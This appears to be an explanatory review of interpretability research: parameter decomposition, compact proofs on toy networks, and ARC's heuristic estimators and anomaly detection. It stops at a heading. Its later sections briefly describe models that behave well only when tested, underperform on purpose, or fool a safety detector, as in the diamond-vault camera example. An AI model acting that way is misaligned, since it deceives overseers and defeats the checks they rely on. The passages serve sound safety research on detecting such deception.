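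Query 316 also works with key 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "and". In most heads this interaction is stronger at longer distances. One head attends to such tokens many places back, while others attend only a few places back. This could help the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation, though the researchers did not trace how later layers use the information.

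### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Both of those behaviours involve a query that is nearly always important, whereas query 308 is more selective. It has a high activation, meaning a large dot product with its read direction, on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and not after "she" or "they".

The formula for the score explains the difference. Query 308 interacts strongly with only two key subcomponents. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In "she is", the query factor is large, but neither key factor is, so the products are small and removing the query changes little. In "there is", all three factors are large.

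The two pairs have overlapping functions. Both respond to "it is", but in the phrase "make it probable" only the pair with key 218 picks out "it". Both keys tend to be important alongside the same four value subcomponents, so the head copies similar information in either case. Unlike the previous-token pair, these pairs act mainly in one head, with a small contribution from another.

The detector is crude. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the interaction stays strong over long distances. The researchers think a better model might have learned a cleaner version. Their evidence for the detector is also less direct than for the previous-token behaviour, since they rely on the weights, the predicted importances and example texts, without a comparable set of ablations.

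### Attribution graphs are not the computation

These examples stay within a single attention layer. To follow a prediction through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the subcomponents needed for that prediction and whose edges estimate how strongly one affects another. If a and b are the activations of an earlier and a later subcomponent, the strength of the edge is

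(∂b/∂a) · a · g,

where g is the earlier subcomponent's importance. The derivative leaves out any effect that passes through other subcomponents, so the edge shows only the direct influence.

They drew such graphs for a few prompts, including "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her". For another prompt, `<u,v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547, and the graph has 158 subcomponents. The second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to the `v`, partly through query 316 and the two keys described above. This helps activate a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets, so the two attention layers work partly in sequence.

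Ablations support this account. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the v reduced the probability of the closing angle bracket to 0.015. Removing the third layer's instead reduced it to 0.02 and raised the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but favored the wrong kind. Removing two MLP subcomponents further on reduced the angle bracket's probability to 0.046.

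An attribution graph is a useful map of where information goes, but one cannot calculate the model's output from it. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls it "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact. A full explanation would be a computational graph, an algorithm that someone could run in place of the model and that works in the same way. Each edge of a computational graph would need a function, whereas an attribution graph gives each edge only a single number that applies to one prompt.

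Even on that one prompt, the attribution can be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, and a single subcomponent supplies the whole 6. The softmax then gives the first token 0.9975 of the attention. At that point a small change in the score has almost no effect, so the derivative is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by 6 gives an attribution of 0.015. But removing the subcomponent would make the scores equal and reduce the first token's attention to 0.5, a drop more than 30 times as large as the attribution.

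Turning the subcomponents into a computational graph should be fairly easy for matrices that read directly from the residual stream, because their inputs are close to simple sums of earlier outputs. It is hard for matrices that come after the neurons or the attention heads, where subcomponents interact nonlinearly.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should discourage interactions between subcomponents of unrelated circuits, because any such interaction would cause errors. They also roughly measured how much pairs of subcomponents in each MLP layer interact, based on how strongly they connect to the same neurons and how often they are active together. In the first layer, most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the strong interactions were between subcomponents of the same component, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all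 the others. However, the measure does not show how much an interaction affects the output, and the researchers do not yet know whether the interactions are simple enough for anyone to work out the full algorithm.

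## The case for compact proofs

Even if someone worked out a full algorithm for a network, other researchers would need a way to check it. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case in which two teams studied the same kind of small network on the same task and published explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

Jason Gross, who led the first work on compact proofs, judges an explanation by the guarantee it makes possible. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof and a guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

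Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of scoring explanations because the proofs were so hard to get. Gross mainly wants to use it on explanations that are produced automatically. A language model can already label every neuron in another model, but it is hard to know how far to trust the labels, and a system trained to produce good explanations would exploit any weakness in the score. The slides in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) list automation as one reason to want such a score, along with the hope that interpretability could produce formal guarantees.

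### What counts as a proof

A verifier V is a program that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a number. It must satisfy

V(θ, E) ≤ the true accuracy of the network with weights θ

for all weights and all explanations. The explanation may be incomplete, mistaken or deliberately misleading, and the number still has to be a valid lower limit. Without this rule, an explanation could consist of the claim that the accuracy is 100%. With it, a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee.

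Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A verifier can also run the network on only half of the inputs, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 50% if all those answers are right. An explanation demonstrates understanding only if it guarantees a higher accuracy than this kind of partial check does with the same amount of computation.

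The full proof consists of a written argument that the verifier never overstates the accuracy, whatever the weights, and a record of running the verifier on one particular network. The argument is short compared with the record, so researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They don't count the time spent studying the network to find the explanation.

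Gross had considered a test called causal scrubbing. It replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Gross thinks well of the test, but it measures only faithfulness, so the whole network passes perfectly as an explanation of itself. Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't solve this problem, because a single part could contain the whole computation. Asking for a short description of the network doesn't solve it either. If a network always returns the largest of its inputs, "it returns the largest input" is a perfect and very short description, but it leaves out how the network finds that input. A compact proof has to connect the explanation to the actual weights, and this connection takes up most of the proof's length.

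### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests the idea on the Max-of-K task, in which a transformer reads K numbers and must return the largest. The researchers used K = 4 and whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The transformer has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and these models got 99.92% of sequences right on average.

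If we ignore the order of the numbers, which hardly matters, multiplying out the weights reduces such a model to three tables of 64 by 64 entries:

- The query-key table gives the attention score for each pair of a final number, from which the model makes its prediction, and a number it can attend to.
- The output-value table shows how much attending to each number raises or lowers each possible answer.
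- The direct table shows what the final number contributes to each answer without going through the attention head.

The query-key table is close to rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second largest about 13. The attention score barely depends on the final number, but it rises by an average of 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the sequence (50, 49, 20, 20), about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest goes to 49.

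In the output-value table, each number except those below about 7 raises its own answer more than any other answer. Only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers. The entries in the direct table are too small to affect the answer much. So the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

This account is easy to believe, and ordinary interpretability research might have stopped there. The researchers instead asked how much each part of the account could reduce the checking a proof requires. The brute-force proof uses none of the account and runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. This is feasible for sequences of four numbers, but adding a fifth would multiply the number of sequences by 64.

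**Splitting a sequence into simpler ones.** The first saving depends only on the model consisting of these separate paths. Take the sequence (10, 50, 30, 20). The model gets it wrong if some wrong answer ends up ahead of 50. Once we multiply through by the softmax's denominator, each number adds its own term to the wrong answer's lead, apart from the small effects of order. Let A be the joint contribution of the 50 and the final 20, and let g(10) and g(30) be the contributions of the other two numbers. The wrong answer stays behind 50 if A + g(10) + g(30) is negative.

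If the model gets both (10, 50, 10, 20) and (30, 50, 30, 20) right, then A + 2g(10) and A + 2g(30) are both negative, so their average, A + g(10) + g(30), is negative too. The model must therefore also get the original sequence right, and there is no need to run it on that sequence. This means the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order, which leaves fewer than 64³ × 4 cases, or about a million. The researchers call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens the model can read (here 64).

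The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A typical model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, but the proof does not rule out errors on about 790,000.

**Treating small numbers as one case.** To use less compute, a proof must avoid checking every trio of numbers. Judging by the average step in the query-key table, if the largest number is 50, any number at least five below it gets at least 480 times less attention. The proof can treat all of those numbers as one case and assume that the model copies from the worst of them. It also uses one worst-case bound on the direct table for each answer, instead of checking the table against every possible largest number. The number of cases then grows only with the square of the vocabulary size, and the guarantee falls to 70.2%.

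Much of what remains depends on making these worst-case assumptions carefully. Suppose the proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g. In case A, f is 5 and g is within 0.1 of −4. In case B, f is 1 and g is within 0.1 of 0. The true minimum is 0.9 in both cases. Minimising f and g separately gives 1 − 4.1 = −3.1, because it combines f from case B with g from case A. If the proof first adds g's average in each case to f, the sum is 1 in both, and only the remaining variation of up to 0.1 needs a worst-case assumption, which gives 0.9. This works because g hardly varies within a case, which the researchers knew from studying the model. Without this step, the guarantee would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

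Computing the full query-key table means multiplying several matrices. A proof can avoid this by using only the table's rank-one part and bounding the effect of the rest. The accompanying table shows how much this weakens the proof's guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated as one case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
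| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one part of the query-key table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a similar shortcut for the direct table | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Cheapest treatment of the query-key table | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The later shortcuts save little or no computation on a model this small. They would matter for larger models, because the computation needed with them grows more slowly with model size. The last row shows the main difficulty. That proof approximates each of the matrices behind the query-key table separately, and its bound has to allow for the small, patternless errors in each combining in the worst possible way, which they mostly don't do in the real model.

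### Does a better explanation give a better proof?

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, of which 100 were variants of the shorter kind, and ran them on all 151 models. They checked the method on another 604 models with other values of K. To measure how much understanding a strategy uses, they counted the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were true. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each possible answer to each sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the shorter ones 2¹² or 2¹³. So the shorter proofs use more understanding, but the measure partly guarantees this, because a proof with fewer free numbers has less to check.

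Comparing different models under the same strategy is more informative. The rank-one explanation was more faithful to some of the 151 models because their query-key tables were closer to rank one, and the same kind of proof gave tighter guarantees for those models. In the clearest case, the ratio of the two largest singular values explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This is decent evidence that guarantees tend to be tighter when the explanation is more faithful, but much of the variation must come from something else.

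The proofs also showed where the researchers' understanding of the model was incomplete. The researchers could not find an efficient way to check the output-value table without multiplying it out. They think this is partly because their explanation does not cover how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. However, they concede that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the model. Two follow-up projects did better at producing such insights.

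### Two explanations of the same network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the networks that two earlier teams had explained in incompatible ways. Their main example is a network that combines rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives the same result as one of the 120. The network has one layer of neurons. It takes two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the combined rearrangement z, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

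In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron instead sorts the rearrangements into subsets called cosets and treats every member of a subset alike. Wu and colleagues found a structure underlying both observations. The network typically uses five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement reorders these vectors just as it reorders the five objects. Each neuron works with a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and together the neurons cover all 25 pairs.

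Changing x or y only changes which pair each neuron handles. After relabelling the pairs, the network's output for a candidate answer z is

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs, ρ turns a rearrangement into a matrix, a is a fixed vector, and x⁻¹ means undoing x. The inputs and the answer appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. An ideal network of this form therefore behaves in the same way on every input, and a single run is enough to check all 14,400.

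Real networks only approximate the formula, so the verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build the ideal network closest to the real one.
2. Compute how far ahead the right answer is in the ideal network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones on each input.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than that difference.

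If the right answer leads by 10 and the outputs can differ by at most 7, the real network must be right. If they might differ by 12, the input does not count towards the guarantee, even if the network is right.

The researchers applied this verifier to 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and the advantage should grow for larger groups. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to nothing for about half. A verifier based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them.

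Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a good guarantee did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the pairs were missing. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the average for the other 45 was near zero. The researchers looked for these faults only after the proofs had failed, but the faults are visible in the weights, independently of the proof. The networks in which a varied also had a worse loss and larger weights, as one would expect if training had got stuck in a poorer solution.

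Ablation-style experiments had not revealed any of this. Stander and colleagues had used such experiments to support the coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results also seemed to support it. A tight proof is much harder to obtain by accident. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a verifier may do it badly. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset explanation, which does describe real properties of the neurons.

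### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds numbers modulo 59. Unlike max-of-K models, the network has an MLP layer, with 512 neurons. Earlier work had shown that such networks place the numbers on a circle and that the MLP layer has to double an angle, turning k(a + b)/2 into k(a + b) for a few frequencies k. Researchers had established this by running the layer on every input, but nobody had explained how the neurons doubled the angle.

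Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase φ. It responds to the cosine of the incoming angle shifted by φ, and its effect on the answer c varies with the cosine of kc shifted by 2φ. If the network had infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. With a finite number of neurons, the layer approximates the integral as in a school calculus exercise, by adding up rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its phase as the position and its weights as the width.

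This makes a short proof possible. After the researchers set aside a linear part of the ReLU, which is easy to handle, the remaining curve has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance r from a neuron's phase it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2r. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c at once.

For the network's four main frequencies, the proof limited the error to between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the integral. The actual error was only 3–5%. A simpler limit that ignores the neurons' positions is 85%, so the explanation helps, but the guarantee is still more than ten times too loose. It also covers only one part of the layer's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole network. Some rectangles overestimate the curve and their neighbours underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel.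 The guarantee is loose because Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to prove how much.

They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. In those 100 networks, 82% of the frequencies approximated the integral closely, and the median limit on their error was 40%. The analysis also explained why the real networks did not produce the weak outputs that the formula predicts for certain pairs of numbers. Their neurons carry a smaller signal at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in exactly those cases.

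### Towards language models

Gross concluded from these projects that nonlinearities are the hardest part of a network to compress and deserve more attention. A second lesson is that explaining one behaviour on a few prompts hardly shortens a proof about a whole model. Gross told Filan that attribution-based parameter decomposition and crosscoders (SAEs trained on the residual stream at all layers at once) looked the most promising because they try to explain everything a network does on all its data.

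In early 2025, Gross was advising a project to turn crosscoders into proofs about language models. The verifier would first calculate the model's loss as if the crosscoder were perfect. It would then bound the crosscoder's errors and check how strongly each pair of features interacts inside the network. Each pair takes roughly one run of the model, so 10,000 features would need about 100 million runs, regardless of the dataset's size. Gross had not worked out whether this would take less computation than brute force for a real model, and said it might not.

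Gross also expected the resulting guarantees to be empty, because the error bounds would grow too fast from layer to layer. The project's more realistic aim was to use the calculation to find which features interact most, and so where a crosscoder's account of the model is incomplete. This could be useful even without a proof, but it is much less ambitious than a guarantee.

### Small models, known tasks and fixed inputs

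All the guarantees so far concern tiny networks on tasks with a known right answer. *Evaluating Explanations*, one of whose two authors also worked on the group-operation proofs, rates the method highly but calls extending it to much larger models an open problem. Gross says that, by the standard of compact proofs, existing interpretability research "is horrible" and barely improves on brute force. He expects that a proof about today's large models could take only very simple shortcuts, such as treating two capitalisations of the same word as one case, and still give a useful guarantee.

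One reason is that a proof also has to cover everything the network does not do. Gross compares this with explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes involved, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that could stop them. ARC, which supported the Max-of-K work, responds by replacing the proof with an estimate.

Gross suggests changing the network. If a system is important enough, its developers could fine-tune it to remove the noise that makes proofs fail, or have an AI write a simpler program that works on the same principles. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about networks modified in this way, though the proofs would take a lot of work. In most cases, Gross would prefer to have an AI write ordinary code and prove it safe. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't explain the original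 network.

Needing a known task is less of a limitation, because a theorem can use any score that a program can calculate. For a language model, this could be the loss on a set of texts, or whether a second model classifies an answer as harmless. But the theorem guarantees only the score, which may be a poor measure of what we care about.

A more serious problem is that guaranteeing average accuracy over a fixed set of inputs doesn't guarantee safety. Random testing can also estimate that average with less compute. Testing a Max-of-4 model on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, far closer than the cubic proof does. As Filan pointed out, proofs should be most valuable for rare and disastrous failures, which an average can hide.

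Gross has three replies. First, proofs of this kind divide the inputs into cases and find the worst result in each, so the same proof can give dangerous cases more weight, although the guarantee might become much weaker. Second, the set of inputs can be very large, such as all sequences of tokens up to a certain length, so that it includes every input the model will receive in use. This works only if the guarantee is almost perfect. Meaningful text is a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so a guarantee that covers 99.9% of them could still leave out every meaningful text.

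The third reply is that a sufficiently short proof of even a weak safety property would reveal how the model works. Gross gave the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Such a proof would also rule out attackers running their own code in the browser, since that code could print without a click. Similarly, a short proof that a model's answers look safe to another model should show why they look safe, and people could then judge whether they really are. This assumes that someone could read the proof, and that the explanation behind a short proof of one property would also be informative about others. Filan replied that a compact proof must be very hard to get if it would achieve so much, and became more pessimistic about finding one. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

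## The case for heuristic explanations

ARC thinks guarantees for large networks are unworkable because it is generally very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. It proposes assuming there is none until someone finds some, and making the best possible estimate on that basis.

Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. A researcher who reads the weights between them will conclude that the first helps to activate the second. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels this effect, but researchers normally assume that none does unless they see signs of it.

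### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such estimates. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we should treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, then revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

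Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, that gives 5,239.

The two events are connected. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 reduces that chance by a quarter, and larger primes reduce it slightly further. Together these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to 6,917. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

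The same method can fail completely. The only consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the first step again predicts 5,239 such pairs below a million, and the method gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many. As Christiano and colleagues explain, its probabilities allow for chance variation, but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

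They nevertheless think such arguments are widely useful. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because nobody has a formal test of whether a heuristic argument is valid.

### How an estimate differs from a proof

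ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 changes it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

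The first proof was sound, but it moved the estimate away from the true value. Someone who chose arguments to mislead could usually move it much further. Unlike the verifier in a compact proof, a heuristic estimator guarantees nothing, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the arguments were searched for.

A good estimator should still obey some rules. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof it is given as an argument. It also should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate, it should already have raised it.

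In 2022, ARC knew of no estimator that met its full list of requirements. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues tried to make the rule about errors precise by requiring the errors to average to zero over a range of problems. They showed that one natural version of this requirement is computationally intractable even for products of correlated, normally distributed numbers. The lack of a general estimator is a serious gap because the approach depends on an algorithm that can use explanations.

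### Surprise accounting

ARC also needs a way to compare explanations. Surprise accounting gives each explanation a single score in bits, instead of the two scores of a compact proof, its length and its guarantee. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The score is the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things had to "just work out") plus the surprise that remains in the behavior given the explanation.

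ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, all of which feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. If each output were equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, this would be 256 bits of surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
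|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise for each of the 256 inputs. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to specify and barely lowers the total. But together with the last pattern, which takes 7 bits, it shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

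The best explanation here is also a proof, but the second and third rows show that a partial explanation can earn credit without proving anything. Surprise accounting can also accept a lookup table, which the requirements for parameter decomposition were partly designed to exclude. A table may be the best explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts, but if the network follows a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total than a table.

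The count depends on what we treat as equally likely beforehand. That is easy to decide for this circuit, because ARC chose the gates of the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its opposite. It is harder for a trained network, because training has already selected the weights for good performance. ARC expects to account for this selection by building the explanation while the network trains.

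### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that there are explanations to find. ARC bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, the principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, most mathematicians would look for an explanation rather than accept it as luck.

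Some coincidences happen by luck, so applying the principle requires a way to tell which ones are outrageous. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, suggests using the length of the statement that describes the coincidence. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 statements. If each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck and would need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only when it is so unlikely that luck would probably not produce even one like it among all the equally simple statements.

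The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about 1,000 of these would also produce an output that ends in ten zeros. The chance that none did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

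Some circuits have this property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for a reason that a short explanation can express. More precisely, there should be a fast verifier that accepts some short explanation for every such circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The remaining 1% lets the verifier be wrong about a few circuits, whereas a proof verifier can never be wrong.

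The conjecture dates from 2023, and ARC has not worked on it directly for some time. But *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes it as "at least partly load-bearing" for ARC's belief in its whole approach. If it turned out to be false for a good reason, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained, and change direction.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set itself the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see it even once. ARC points out that someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with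 about 3 million samples in all.

Three million samples is a rough minimum, because a million samples will contain each condition only once on average. A reliable estimate might need 100 times as many, which would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. Whether the conditions are independent matters much more than the exact number of samples. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The reduction in sampling therefore depends on understanding both the conditions and how they are related.

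The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's general conjecture about such estimates. It concerns a network M that takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, and returns a number. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G that works for every setting θ of the weights, given a suitable explanation π. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε above zero, the estimator must meet three conditions:

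1. It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its error is no larger than that of sampling, on average over random contexts:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]
3. It is mechanistic.

In the formula, E_x and E_c are averages over random inputs and random contexts, and Var_x is the variance of the output over random inputs. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For example, an ε of 0.01 allows enough time for about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs yes or no, and outputs yes half the time, the estimate must typically be within about half a percentage point of the true average.

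The context c prevents the explanation from just stating the correct average for the estimator to copy. The explanation has to be fixed before c is drawn at random, and a context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each. If the network were a chess program, c might be a position and x the random moves of its opponent. The estimator has to do well only on average over contexts, because some contexts could encode a difficult program of their own, which an explanation of the network would not cover.

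### What "mechanistic" means

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, because sampling satisfies the first two. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator calculates the average from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would add up the 100 known outputs and still use 0 as the average for the other million or so inputs, giving an overall average of about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this is a terrible estimate. ARC replies that such a network must have a short explanation for always outputting 1, and that the estimator should reach an estimate of 1 only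 from that explanation.

This caution makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it expects a test, because its behavior on the cases we check could be misleading. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies the same rule to every part of the model but makes an exception for data about the world. For example, an estimator may learn from samples how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because nobody can deduce this. The argument is that training may have shaped the model to fool us, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so.

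ARC also has a reason to expect mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems as if it should output 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share an input. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. An explanation can include the shared input. Another possible cause is that only ten of the input bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to specify the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

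If the estimator had time for only 512 of those combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle requires only that the estimator match sampling. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle. So far, ARC has tested the idea mainly on networks with random weights, using a method that tracks how statistics of the activations change from layer to layer.

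### Explanations that people may not be able to read

Most interpretability researchers write explanations for people, but ARC writes them for an algorithm to use. It has two main reasons. First, it doesn't think we can count on people understanding the structures that matter for safety. Second, it wants to explain everything that gives a network its low loss, so it can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as that every feature is a single direction.

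The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* acknowledges that an explanation that seems valid to a person might not count as a valid heuristic argument. Conversely, an explanation that lets an algorithm make excellent estimates might teach a person nothing. If a chess program plays badly on purpose in some positions, an estimator should give it a lower chance of winning there, but would never report that the program had stopped trying to win.

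This approach gives interpretability a clear measure of success. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, presents the MSP as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This standard is more objective than asking whether an explanation seems convincing, but it is incomplete until "mechanistic" is defined.

### Rare failures and unusual reasons

The first intended use is to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically. ARC imagines a detector, perhaps built from other AI models, that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers could search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely and train the model to avoid these failures. They would need to know the probability of a catastrophe after each change, and sampling is far too slow if catastrophes are rare. A good mechanistic estimator could give them a probability to train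 against even if nobody had ever seen the model fail.

A capable model might also learn to fool the detector. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers judge it by what the cameras show. The cameras normally show a diamond because it is there, but they would also show one if the AI had put a photograph in front of the lens. Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's idea for telling these cases apart. It would start with an explanation of why outputs look safe during training, then flag any input on which the output looks safe for a different reason. Training would penalise the model for these anomalies as well as for visible catastrophes.

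This would be extremely useful because it could catch deception that no human or AI overseer could see in the output, but it is much less developed than the first use. According to the 2026 account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner". The account also expresses doubt that anyone at ARC can yet say how it would work.

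### Objections to the premises

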